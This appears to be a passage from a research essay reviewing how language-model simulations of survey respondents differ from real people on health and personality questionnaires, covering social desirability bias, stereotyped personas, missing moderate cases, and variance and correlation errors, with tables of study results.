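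The lifestyle test gives a similar result. GPT-4o scored 64.37 when given the items one at a time and 72.61 when given them together. The human mean was 73.9 with a standard deviation of 9.61, so the scores were 1.0 and 0.1 standard deviations too low, and the more flattering answers almost matched the human average.

The table shows the gaps for all four models, first with the items presented separately and then together. It reverses the sign for the lifestyle test so that a positive number always means the model's answers were less healthy than people's. The human mean and standard deviation are about 3.0 and 3.4 for anxiety, and 3.84 and 3.47 for alcohol.

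| Model | Depression | Anxiety | Alcohol | Lifestyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +4.2 → +0.8 | +3.8 → +1.4 | −0.4 → +0.4 | +1.3 → −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | +3.0 → +1.3 | +2.9 → +1.3 | −0.2 → −0.3 | +1.0 → +0.1 |
| o1-mini | +3.3 → +1.6 | +3.3 → +1.6 | +2.7 → +1.9 | +1.4 → +0.1 |
| o1 | +3.0 → +2.4 | +3.0 → +2.1 | +2.3 → +1.0 | +1.5 → +0.3 |

In all 14 comparisons where the answers became significantly more flattering, they also moved closer to the human mean. Only GPT-4o mini's alcohol score became clearly less flattering. It went from 1.37 points below the human mean to 1.32 points above it, so it ended up about as far away as it had started.

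Answers can therefore become less flattering without becoming more accurate. Suppose an anti-alignment instruction moved GPT-4o's answers to the complete depression questionnaire from 7.34 to 13.50. Someone who compared only the two sets of simulated answers would find a large drop in flattery, about 1.8 human standard deviations, and might well report a success, even though the error would have more than doubled.

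On the depression test, GPT-4o shows a large social desirability bias when its answers are compared between prompts, but none when they are compared with people's answers, because even its more flattering answers describe someone more depressed than average.

*How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* found that GPT-4o scored high on social desirability and warned that it might under-report substance use and psychological distress on health questionnaires. In O'Malley's data, GPT-4o reported slightly less drinking than the human sample but far more distress, which would have been hard to predict from personality tests.

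### Why the simulated public looked so unwell

O'Malley uses the human averages only as a rough guide and doesn't test the differences statistically. The prompt gave no age or sex, so each model may have answered as a typical person who doesn't match the human samples. Those samples also differ from each other, since the alcohol figures come from participants of European ancestry in a genetic study and the lifestyle figures were published by 1984. A gap of 0.1 on the lifestyle test is too small to mean much.

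The depression gap is harder to explain by assumed age. In every age group that Kliem and colleagues report, at least 96 per cent of people scored 13 or less, so 13.50 would not be a typical score in any of them.

The way O'Malley assembled the single-item totals doesn't explain the gap either. Each total combines answers from separate sessions, so no trial represents one person who is consistently low or cheerful. High and low answers tend to cancel, which helps explain why GPT-4o mini's totals had a standard deviation of only 0.94. But combining answers this way narrows the spread without changing the average.

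A more likely explanation is that models avoid the ends of the scale. The middle of the scale is 1.5, and with the items alone, the average answer was 1.5 to 1.9 on the depression test and 1.9 to 2.3 on the anxiety test. A noncommittal answer gives a fairly ordinary score on a personality item but suggests illness on a symptom questionnaire, because most people answer "not at all" to most symptom items. A respondent who cautiously chose "several days" for all nine depression symptoms would score 9, higher than about 92 per cent of the German sample.

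Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, found the same tendency in GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7. The models filled in an eight-item version of the depression questionnaire for 120 demographic groups. People gave the lowest answer to 75 per cent of the items, and the models gave it to 34 per cent. Simulated scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that had a human benchmark, although the prompt had told the models to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms in the US population. (The prompt also called the respondent a patient. Keough estimates that roughly half of the excess would remain in a comparison with people visiting a doctor.)

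Yet none of the 14,400 simulated respondents in the main comparison scored 20 or more, the most severe range, while about 0.6 per cent of US adults did. An instruction to admit to more symptoms might produce some of these severe cases, but it would also raise the scores of all the simulated people who already had too many symptoms.

O'Malley doubts that middling answers explain the whole pattern, because the alcohol scores don't fit. This argument works for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which answered near the bottom of the scale, but less well for the o1 models. O'Malley describes the o1 models' alcohol answers as well above the midpoint, but their averages of 11.7 and 13.1 are below 20, the midpoint of the 40-point test, so a pull towards the middle could have raised them.

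The longer prompt may also have contributed to the shift. A whole questionnaire contains more clinical language than a single item, which could make a model answer more formally and clinically even if it didn't infer that anyone was evaluating it. O'Malley still considers recognition the most likely explanation, mainly because Salecha and colleagues produced a similar shift with one item by naming the test. That experiment used a personality questionnaire, though, and nobody has repeated it with these health questionnaires. Padding the single items with neutral questions, as O'Malley suggests, would separate the effect of recognition from that of prompt length.

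### Why one adjustment would not fit every case

O'Malley concludes that no "single global adjustment" can correct the effect, because its size and direction depend on the questionnaire and the model family. For example, when the depression items were presented together, o1 averaged 11.16. Subtracting 7 points (two human standard deviations) would bring that to 4.16, fairly close to human scores. But the same subtraction would put GPT-4o mini at −1.38, below the test's minimum of zero.

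A general instruction has the same problem even within one model. To match the human averages, GPT-4o would have to report slightly more drinking and far less depression. "Do not give flattering answers" might help with the drinking answers, but it encourages the model to report more depression.

Newer models also differ in how their answers change when they see a whole questionnaire at once. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) gave the anxiety test to several models in the role of therapy clients. ChatGPT, using a GPT-5-class model in extended-thinking mode, scored 12 when the items came one at a time and 0 when they came together. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 15 to 19 and Gemini 3.0 Fast from 7 to 16. Gemini often kept reporting symptoms even after it had identified the test. The models were describing themselves, not a member of the public, so their scores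 can't be compared with human averages, but they show that seeing the whole questionnaire doesn't always make a model's answers more flattering.

The error also varies between groups of simulated people. Keough found that scores were too high by 2.75 points for high-income personas and 5.48 for low-income ones. The second figure falls to 4.21 when the human comparison group is on Medicaid, as the personas were. Black adults in the US average 0.33 points more than white adults, but the simulated difference was close to zero, and subtracting the same number from every score would not restore it.

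A lower total would not make the pattern of symptoms realistic either. In *The Average Patient* (2026), 17 models played people with a stated severity of depression. When the stated severity was mild, the median score was 12, although the mild range ends at 9. The models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99 per cent of high-scoring questionnaires, compared with 47 to 62 per cent for real people with the same totals. Real patients with severe depression often lack one or two symptoms, and a doctor has to find out which.

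Telling the model in the prompt that people with the same severity differ from one another helped only a little. The most effective prompt in that comparison stated a target total and included five questionnaires filled in by real people. For the typical model, this raised the share of totals in the intended range from 39 to 83 per cent, and the variation between simulated patients from 16 to 48 per cent of the human level. The improvement came from the human data, which an anti-alignment instruction does not contain.

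### People understate their problems too

These comparisons treat human answers as the target, but people don't report everything on health questionnaires. In *Mental health screening amongst police officers*, Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2021) had 90 Australian officers answer the same questions twice, first for their employer and then in a confidential survey. The officers reported to their employer only 76 per cent of the symptoms they later disclosed in confidence. Those with the most severe symptoms held back the most, so lowering the cutoff score for a warning sign would not solve the problem. The employer's survey always came first, which could have made officers more aware of their symptoms when they took the confidential one. The difference for depression alone was not significant.

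In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) avoided the problem of order by giving British military personnel in Iraq either an anonymous questionnaire or one that asked for contact details. The odds of reporting symptoms of post-traumatic stress were about three times as high on the anonymous version, according to *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces*.

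Even if people under-report their symptoms, it seems very unlikely that GPT-4o's score of 13.50 is closer to the truth than the human average. If people reported only 76 per cent of their depressive symptoms, a measured average of 2.9 would correspond to a true average of about 3.8. For 13.50 to be right, people would have to be hiding almost four fifths of their symptoms. Questionnaires can also overstate depression. *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* notes that social desirability may lower reported symptoms, but also that the eight-item test wrongly flags more people as depressed in general surveys than in clinics.

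Drinking is different because survey answers can be compared with sales records. *Drinking pattern is more strongly associated with under-reporting of alcohol consumption* reports that adults in Great Britain said they drank an average of 11.5 units a week, while UK sales came to 20.4 units per adult. Some of the difference comes from heavy drinkers who never take part in surveys. Blood tests show under-reporting more directly. *Integrating Phosphatidylethanol to Enhance Alcohol Quantification in Steatotic Liver Disease* describes a US study of 279 patients with liver disease, in which 58 per cent had drunk more than they said. Among those who reported little or no drinking, blood tests indicated at least moderate use in 86 per cent.

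The right target therefore depends on what the simulation is for. O'Malley distinguishes imitating people faithfully from measuring the truth. To predict the results of an alcohol survey, a researcher needs simulated respondents who understate their drinking as much as real ones do. But even a simulation that matched the survey answers perfectly would underestimate how much people drink, so measuring that requires sales figures or blood tests.

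Training doctors requires a different kind of prompt. A student learning to ask about alcohol needs a simulated patient who drinks heavily but admits to only part of it, so the prompt has to state both how much the patient drinks and how much they will admit to. O'Malley suggests explicitly prompting for disapproved behaviour as one possible way to make simulated patients less sanitised, but has not tested it. If that instruction also made the patient admit everything at the first question, the student would have nothing to uncover.

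## Stereotypes that appear when personas are given less approved traits

When a prompt makes a simulated person less admirable, the model fills in that person's other characteristics. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) changed a few questionnaire answers to raise one unflattering trait, and the share of LGBTQ+ people in GPT-4o's simulated population rose from about 30 to 94 per cent.

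### From questionnaire answers to a person

The experiment started with 826 completed copies of a short personality questionnaire derived from the work of psychologists Hans and Sybil Eysenck. GPT-4o had filled them in while playing university students in an earlier study, so the experiment had no human respondents. Five models read the copies one at a time and wrote a biography to fit each set of answers. They also had to supply an age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, political orientation and location, none of which the questionnaire asks about.

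The questionnaire has 24 yes/no questions, six for each of four scales. Neuroticism here covers changeable moods, worry, nerves, loneliness and feeling fed up. Psychoticism is a misleading name, because none of its questions concerns psychosis. A person gets one point for each of these answers:

- they would take drugs that may have strange or dangerous effects
- they prefer their own way to the rules
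- they think marriage is old-fashioned and should go
- debt would not worry them
- mistakes in their work do not worry them
- they do not think it better to follow society's rules

Psychologists associate high scores with aggression and antisocial behaviour, although someone could score 6 without ever being aggressive. The other two scales measure extraversion and social desirability. On the social desirability scale, known as the Lie scale, respondents score points for claims such as never having cheated at a game.

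Amidei and colleagues made two altered versions of every copy, one with neuroticism set to its maximum of 6 and one with psychoticism set to 6, and left the other answers unchanged. The change to psychoticism was much larger. Neuroticism averaged 3.08 in the original answers, with a standard deviation of 2.42, so its maximum was only 1.2 standard deviations above average. Psychoticism averaged 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.97, so its maximum was 5.3 standard deviations above average.

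### Skews before any change

The simulated populations were already odd when the models worked from the original answers. The average persona was about 30, lived in a large American city and had a job in a field such as accounting, technology, design or research. No model produced any Muslim or Jewish personas. GPT-4o and the two Llama models made about 99 per cent or more of their personas white. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 62 per cent white and 35 per cent Asian, but none Black.

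Other skews varied between models. GPT-3.5 made 91 per cent of its personas women, while Llama 3.2 3B made every one a man. Claude's personas were almost all agnostic, and three quarters of Llama 3.2 3B's were Christian. All five models received the same answers, so these differences must come from the models.

### What changed with the traits

The table shows the populations before and after the researchers raised psychoticism to its maximum. The first three columns of figures are percentages of personas. The last is the average psychoticism score from the personas' own answers to the questionnaire.

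| Model | Non-binary | LGBTQ+ orientation | Progressive | Psychoticism score (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2 → 88.8 | 29.9 → 94.1 | 34.6 → 97.7 | 0.87 → 4.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 → 96.7 | 3.2 → 99.1 | 8.7 → 75.7 | 0.61 → 5.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 3.0 | 37.2 → 69.9 | 0.75 → 4.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 16.5 → 38.7 | 0.96 → 3.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 65.4 → 98.7 | 1.38 → 2.75 |

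GPT-3.5's gender and orientation figures hardly changed, but this is weak reassurance because its personas only partly took on the trait. Llama 3.1 70B's personas scored nearly as high on psychoticism as GPT-4o's, yet only 3 per cent were LGBTQ+, so a model can portray the trait without this stereotype. However, other stereotypes appeared. The share of men rose from 78 to 94 per cent, the share of atheists rose from 2 to 80 per cent, and the share of Christians fell from 61 per cent to zero. Llama 3.2 3B's personas were all straight white men in every condition, but the share who were conservative fell from a third to zero.

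Raising neuroticism had smaller effects, perhaps only because the increase itself was smaller. GPT-4o's non-binary and LGBTQ+ shares both rose to about 40 per cent. Claude's fell from 3.2 to 1.4 per cent, and its share of women rose from 88 to 98 per cent.

Some of these shifts go in the direction that research on people predicts. Amidei and colleagues cite studies that link psychoticism with being male, liberal, creative and less religious. They know of none that links it with being LGBTQ+, and they worry that models treat minority identities as signs of a disordered personality. Even where the direction is right, the size is not believable. Centrists made up 64.5 per cent of GPT-4o's original population and 0.4 per cent of the high-psychoticism one, a larger difference than any ordinary correlation between personality and politics could produce.

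It is less clear that the models linked these identities with being a bad person. The questions they were given are mostly about convention, including one about abolishing marriage, so a model may simply associate unconventional people with unconventional identities. One published example fits this reading. From the original answers, GPT-4o described a heterosexual woman who works as a freelance writer in Boston. When four answers were changed, about debt, drugs, marriage and mistakes at work, it described a non-binary freelance artist in Portland with "a bold and curious streak", who has a strong moral compass and has never cheated or taken advantage of anyone.

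So the less approved person is still idealised. The researchers had not changed the answers on the Lie scale, which helps explain the artist's spotless record. GPT-4o's high-psychoticism personas averaged 5.85 out of 6 on that scale. People who are scrupulously honest but also ignore debts and take dangerous drugs are presumably fairly rare, and Amidei and colleagues suggest that such unlikely combinations of traits may push a model towards stereotypes.

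### From a trait score to an instruction

None of this tests an anti-alignment instruction, so any conclusion about one is an inference. It seems a reasonable one, because the instruction gives a model even less information than a trait score does. The model could make each persona a little less ideal in its own way, as real people are, or it could use a stereotype of a flawed person.

Average scores may not distinguish these cases, because a population of mild rebels could show the same fall in agreeableness that Bai and colleagues found. Answers to unrelated questions would be more useful. If an instruction against flattering answers also made simulated voters less religious, it would have changed the kind of people being simulated.

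I expect an instruction to have a much smaller effect than those in the table. Few prompts would push a trait five standard deviations from its average, and most survey personas already state a gender and often a political party, so the model does not have to supply them. The risk of stereotypes is greatest when a researcher adds the instruction while the model is still writing the biographies.

### Severe cases in place of moderate ones

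Most of the direct evidence of caricature comes from prompts that describe a flawed or ill person, not from prompts that ask for realism. This evidence suggests that moderate problems are harder for models to portray than severe ones.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, used five published case descriptions of real patients whose scores on a standard questionnaire (scale 0 to 6) were known. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, played each patient about 50 times. The most severely ill patient scored 5.25, and the models' averages were close, from 4.91 to 5.68. The mildest case scored 2.64, but the models' averages ranged from 4.08 to 5.37.

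The error was concentrated in questions about weight and body shape, where the models reported nearly maximal distress for all five patients. They did adjust their answers about dieting to the case. Haase and colleagues call this selective stereotyping. Four of the models also played a healthy person and scored between 0.00 and 0.27, so the error wasn't a general habit of reporting symptoms. The models could portray healthy or very ill people but little in between, a gap the researchers call the "missing middle".

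The models gave much the same scores whether the prompt contained a full life history or only a diagnosis, some basic facts and the frequency of symptoms. This is evidence against the idea that richer biographies will make simulated people realistic, although a diagnosis is an unusually strong cue and may outweigh the rest of a description.

Older models have a similar problem with ordinary personality traits. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) found that when a model failed to portray a middling level of a trait, the text usually came across as high or low. In an example from *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025), Claude 3 Sonnet had to play someone neither stable nor neurotic and produced "an erratic, inconsistent mess" who swings between emotional extremes. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025)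 reports that when prompts asked for a low level of a trait, scores tended to fall close to the bottom of the scale. Most people score well above the bottom, so asking for a "low" level without giving a number is risky.

Models also exaggerate when the prompt asks them to misrepresent themselves. *The Average Patient* draws on an experiment in which uninjured students faked injuries to get a tuition discount. These students answered "not at all" to symptoms about 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total score, so they left some symptoms out, as real patients do. The 17 models gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often, even when they played someone with a real injury. Changing the role from patient to pretender made 15 of the models report higher totals and choose "extremely" more often. The students who pretended did not have higher totals than the injured ones, though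 the comparison is rough because only 39 students pretended.

Results from fiction are slightly more hopeful. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 characters, divided equally between moral paragons, good people with flaws, egoists and villains. Other language models then deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character. The average scores were 3.21, 3.14, 2.71 and 2.62, in that order. Scores were almost as high for flawed good characters as for paragons, and most of the drop came between flawed good characters and egoists. When playing manipulative and deceitful characters, the models often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression.

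Models may portray personas quite well if an anti-alignment instruction produces good people with flaws. Problems would arise if a model interpreted the instruction as a request to portray an egoist.

Caricature can also appear in what a persona believes about others. *The Illusion of Debiasing* gave models questions with too little information to answer, so "unknown" was always correct and any other choice could reveal a stereotype. Personas with low levels of a trait produced the largest rises in stereotyped answers, especially those low in honesty-humility. On questions about physical appearance, these personas reached the maximum score of 100, meaning every answer followed the stereotype, although Llama 3.1 8B already scored 87 without a persona. Someone can be a little greedy or insincere without being prejudiced about looks, but a researcher who wanted only the greed or insincerity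 would get the prejudice too.

In the same study, however, the more virtuous personas resembled people less on one measure. The study measured how far a model's other traits moved for each point of change in the requested trait, and compared this with the pattern in 25,914 people. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error was 0.34 points when the prompt asked for a low level of the trait and 0.69 when it asked for a high level. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because a model that already scores near the top of a scale can't move much further, and dividing by a small change magnifies any error.

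### Unstable answers and human variety

A less approved persona may also give less consistent answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models the same personality questions in 250 different orders. They compared a helpful assistant persona with four others: a Buddhist monk, a teacher, a person with antisocial personality disorder, and a person with schizophrenia.

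The abstract says that "misaligned personas" varied significantly more than the assistant, but the detailed results report a significant increase only for schizophrenia, even though both clinical personas scored lower on approved traits and higher on disapproved ones. Schizophrenia is a diagnosis rather than a moral fault, and a model may give disorganised answers as part of playing it. The monk's answers varied less than the assistant's. These results are some evidence that a persona's description affects stability, but little evidence that unflattering traits in general make answers erratic.

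Other studies find too little variation. In Haase and colleagues' study, 30 per cent of the combinations of question and condition produced the same answer in every run. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that simulated people with ADHD barely changed their self-reports over a long conversation, although observers rated the most severe personas as less severe towards the end. The studies disagree about stability partly because their methods differ. Tosato and colleagues reordered the questions and kept earlier answers in the conversation, so an early answer could influence later ones, whereas Haase and colleagues repeated the same questionnaire in the same form.

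More variation might sound welcome, since simulated people usually differ too little. But Tosato and colleagues measured how much one persona disagrees with itself, and human spread is mostly about how much people differ from each other. In an invented example, human scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 0.70. Simulated people differ from one another by only 0.20, but the order of the questions adds random variation of 0.67. The two combine to:

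√(0.20² + 0.67²) ≈ 0.70

The simulated spread now matches the human one exactly. But if the same personas took the test again in a new order, their scores on the two tests would correlate at only 0.20² / 0.70², or about 0.08. When real people retake the eating disorder questionnaire, their scores correlate at 0.81 to 0.94, according to Haase and colleagues.

*The Average Patient* added random noise to simulated depression questionnaires until they varied as much as human ones. It also measured how well each set of answers reproduced the way symptoms tend to occur together in people, with 1 as a perfect match. Other human samples scored 0.53 to 0.77, and the models scored 0.13 to 0.61 before the noise was added and 0.01 to 0.12 after.

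## Two student samples compared with their simulations

Two studies gave the same questionnaire to real and simulated university students, and both compared more than average scores. Neither used an anti-alignment instruction, yet some of the simulated averages were already too unflattering. Other errors would remain even if an instruction corrected every average.

### Italian students

*Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) compared 111 Italian students with two samples of 150 each produced by GPT-4-turbo. The questionnaire had ten items, two for each Big Five trait, which a GPT model had written for an earlier study. For the first sample, the researchers repeatedly told the model to answer as an Italian university student. For the second, each prompt described an individual with a randomly drawn age, gender, field of study, housing situation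 and employment status.

Both simulated samples scored higher than the real students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, the usual flattering pattern, but lower on conscientiousness. The researchers call the simulated profiles "normatively positive", which fits every trait here except conscientiousness. The model may associate students with a lack of diligence. The real students may also have been unusually conscientious, since they had volunteered to fill in a questionnaire.

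An instruction that lowered every approved trait would therefore make the simulation more accurate on three traits and less accurate on the fourth. Bai and colleagues tested an instruction that lowered both agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the same shift here would have widened the gap between simulated and real students on conscientiousness.

The simulated students also differed too little from one another. Real students used most of the answer scale, and the standard deviation of a single item was typically above 1.2. With the general prompt, the answers covered a much narrower range, and on several items they hardly varied. This isn't very surprising, because the prompt was the same every time. The sample is closer to one student answering 150 times than to 150 students. Individual personas recovered part of the spread, but the answers still varied less than the real students'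 did.

### Which traits go together

Five traits form ten pairs, each with a correlation. To compare a simulation with people, Carpi and De Vincenzo correlated the ten human values with the ten simulated ones. A result of 1 means the pattern is the same, and 0 means the human correlations are no help in predicting the simulated ones. The result was 0.37 for the general prompt and 0.08 for the individual personas.

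Among the real students, those who were more neurotic tended to be less extraverted and less open. With the general prompt, most correlations between traits shrank towards zero, but conscientiousness and agreeableness were too strongly correlated. The personas produced stronger correlations, but some had the wrong sign, especially those involving neuroticism. So the prompt that did better on spread did no better on the correlations, and may have done worse.

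The evidence that it did worse is weak. With only ten pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be clearly different from zero, so 0.37 is not reliably higher than 0.08. The human correlations, from a sample of 111, also have margins of error of up to about 0.19 either way. A second group of real students would not have matched the first perfectly, and Carpi and De Vincenzo had no such group to show how close a match is possible. They also tested only one model family, which was old by the time the study appeared.

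The measure ignores the overall strength of the correlations. Suppose, for illustration, that three human correlations are 0.40, −0.30 and 0.10, and the simulated ones are 0.20, −0.15 and 0.05. The two lists correlate perfectly, although every simulated relationship is half as strong as the human one.

Simulated voters tend to have the opposite problem, with opinions that are too strongly correlated. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three models with personas that included a political party and an ideology. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent model, so the problem isn't limited to older models. Within each party, that model's simulated voters also varied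 less than half as much as real ones.

The difference probably comes from what the personas contain. Party bears strongly on many political questions, so a model that relies on it will link all the answers. Housing and field of study give little information about how neuroticism relates to extraversion. Carpi and De Vincenzo suspect that such details prompt a separate stereotype for each trait, which would increase the spread but distort the correlations.

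*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports a similar result for employees. The study gave models the profiles of real employees in Lithuania and compared each simulated answer with that employee's own. For the statement "I don't like changes", the correlation between simulated and real answers averaged only 0.05 across 31 models. The simulated answers mostly followed one line of the profile, in which employees had rated how relevant recent changes at work were to them. This rating correlated at −0.72 with simulated dislike of change, but at only −0.14 with real dislike. One 29-year-old woman rated the changes as highly relevant but still disliked change more than anyone else in her group of 30, choosing 4 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash chose 2 in 19 of its 20 simulations of her.

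### Subtracting a constant

The simplest effect an anti-alignment instruction could have is to lower every score by the same amount. The table shows the trait scores of four invented students before and after an instruction that lowers each score by exactly one point.

| Simulated student | Agreeableness before | Conscientiousness before | Agreeableness after | Conscientiousness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
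| Anna | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Bruno | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Carla | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Dario | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The standard deviation depends on how far each student's score is from the mean. When every score drops by the same amount, the mean drops by that amount too, so these distances don't change. The correlation between the two traits depends on the same distances, so it stays at 0.50.

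If real students averaged 3.5 on agreeableness with a standard deviation of 0.80, the instruction would have made the simulated average match theirs but left the simulated standard deviation at half of theirs. If real students averaged 4.2 on conscientiousness, the same instruction would have widened the gap between the simulated and real averages from 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Even without correction, a model can match people's average answer but miss the differences between them. On the statement about disliking change, real employees averaged 2.07, with a standard deviation of 0.83. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.99, but only because it chose 2 in 552 of its 560 answers. There was no flattery for an instruction to remove, but the simulated employees' answers hardly varied.

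### Why a real instruction is not a constant

A real instruction may not lower every score equally. A simulated person who already gives the lowest answer can't go lower, and a model may treat some personas as more likely to have faults than others. The spread and the correlations could change in either direction, so a researcher has to measure them with and without the instruction.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, whose questionnaires covered work engagement, job performance and attitudes to change. Their standard prompt told the models to use the whole scale and not to adjust for social desirability, because several models had kept choosing the middle answer in pilot runs without that instruction. Even so, the typical model's answers to an item varied only about half as much as people's. Across the 37 models, the average answer was about half a point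 below the human one. A higher answer on these questionnaires is mostly a more favourable one, so the simulated employees probably looked a little worse than the real ones. The instruction may have overcorrected, but this is a guess, because the main experiment had no condition without it.

The researchers then gave six of the models a stronger instruction, telling them to use the extremes of the scale, to vary as a real person would, and not to be too agreeable or too consistent.

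| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of one respondent's answers | 1.19 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Answers at either end of the scale | 27% | 4% | 10% |
| Answers at the midpoint | 21% | 37% | 32% |
| Similarity to human correlations | – | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The instruction clearly did more than subtract a constant, since it recovered almost half of the missing spread. However, the first row measures how much one respondent's answers vary from item to item, whereas Carpi and De Vincenzo measured the spread between people. If every simulated employee chose 1 for the same items and 5 for the others, the item-to-item spread would be large even though all the employees answered identically.

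The correlations between items did not improve. The last row uses much the same measure as the Italian study, but over more than 2,000 pairs of items, so chance affects it far less. For comparison, a held-out group of 53 real employees scored 0.76 against the full sample. The instruction also failed to reduce the models' general tendency to agree, though it explicitly asked for this. That tendency rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.33 human standard deviations above people's. Showing the models three real people's completed questionnaires instead had almost no effect on the spread or the correlations.

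An instruction can also weaken correlations that are too strong, but in a way that doesn't help. Bang and colleagues told models that real people often hold mixed views and don't always follow their party, and also tried richer life stories and more random output. These changes lowered the correlations mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. When Qwen, one of the models, answered the same question twice as the same simulated person, the two answers correlated only 33 to 59 per cent as strongly as those of real people asked ten days apart. When the researchers made the answers as consistent as people's, the match with the human correlations got worse again.

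Building lasting differences into the personas worked better. Bang and colleagues gave each simulated voter a level of political engagement, a set of values and some fixed departures from the party line. They then adjusted the answers so that each party's overall results matched those in a separate half of the human sample. At human-level consistency, this method came closest to the human correlations in all six combinations of model and survey where they made the comparison, though two groups of real people still resembled each other more closely.

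### Spanish students and the Lie scale

*How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* used a much larger human sample. García-González, Fernández-Muñoz and colleagues (2021), in *Eysenck Personality Questionnaire Revised-Abbreviated*, had given the short Eysenck questionnaire to 826 volunteers at Spanish universities. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 826 students with a similar mix of ages and genders, then answered as each of them. (The English-language answers are the ones from which Amidei and colleagues later built their personas.)

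The questionnaire's Lie scale checks for flattering answers, using claims such as never having cheated at a game. One such claim means little, but a person who denies every small fault on the list is either exceptionally virtuous or making themselves look better than they are. The scale doesn't measure dishonesty alone, though. *Personality and suicide risk*, a study that used a longer Japanese version, describes it as covering social naivety and conformity as well as crude pretence.

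The Spanish version scores the Lie scale in reverse, so a low score means more claims of virtue. The table reverses these scores, so 6 means claiming every virtue. Standard deviations are in brackets. Reliability is Cronbach's alpha for the simulated students.

| Scale (0–6) | Real students | Simulated students | Standardised gap | Reliability, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.56 (1.83) | 2.21 (2.67) | −1.28 | 0.97 |
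| Neuroticism | 2.52 (1.85) | 3.28 (2.33) | +0.41 | 0.89 |
| Psychoticism | 1.71 (1.20) | 1.04 (1.05) | −0.56 | 0.58 |
| Lie | 2.71 (1.61) | 5.39 (0.60) | +1.66 | 0.13 |

The simulated students claimed almost every virtue on the list, about twice as many as the real students, and were less rebellious. (The study's separate Lie scores for each field of study imply an average of about 4.4 instead of 5.39. Both can't be right, but even 4.4 would be a full standard deviation above the real students' average.) The simulated students were also more anxious and far less outgoing than the real ones, and neither error is flattering. A researcher who looked only at extraversion and neuroticism would conclude that the model did not idealise students. An instruction that made the simulated students admit to more faults would improve the Lie score, but if it also made them more anxious or less sociable,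 it would widen those gaps.

Extraversion was too high in the Italian simulation and too low in the Spanish one. The models, questionnaires and prompts all differed, so it isn't clear why. But both simulated university students in southern Europe, and an instruction tuned on one could easily make the other worse.

### Too little spread and too much

The Lie scores show extreme variance compression, with a standard deviation of 0.60 in the simulation against 1.61 in people. This erased some real differences. Real men admitted to 0.69 more faults than real women on average, but the simulated difference was only 0.09. Nearly all simulated respondents were close to the maximum, which left almost no room for a larger difference.

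This also helps explain the low reliability of 0.13. Alpha depends on how strongly the items correlate, and they can correlate only if people answer them differently. The Japanese study reports values above 0.70 for the longer Lie scale in people. Halving the number of questions would reduce 0.70 to about 0.54, still far above 0.13. The items may be fine, although the researchers who ran the Spanish simulation suggest reviewing them. If almost every simulated student denies almost every fault, the few remaining admissions may be little more than noise. The low value for psychoticism is less worrying, since that scale is often unreliable in people too.

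Extraversion has the opposite problem, because the simulated students varied more than real ones. A reliability of 0.97 on six yes/no questions implies an average correlation of about 0.84 between the questions, compared with 0.28 for a reliability of 0.70. If every simulated student had scored either 0 or 6, the standard deviation would have been about 2.89, which is close to the actual 2.67. Most of these students must therefore have been sociable in nearly every respect or in almost none. Real people are more mixed, and raising or lowering everyone's score would not make the simulated students more like them in this respect.

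Much of the spread came from differences between fields of study. Simulated business students averaged 4.99 on extraversion, while arts and design students averaged 0.69. On neuroticism, the arts students averaged 5.86 out of 6 and science and engineering students 2.03. The arts students' neuroticism scores had a standard deviation of only 0.41, so they barely varied, even though the spread across the whole sample looks wide. The researchers find it promising that the differences between fields partly match earlier research on real students. The direction may well be right, but the gap in neuroticism is about two standard deviations of the human scores, and it is hard to believe that 80 real arts students would all be so anxious.

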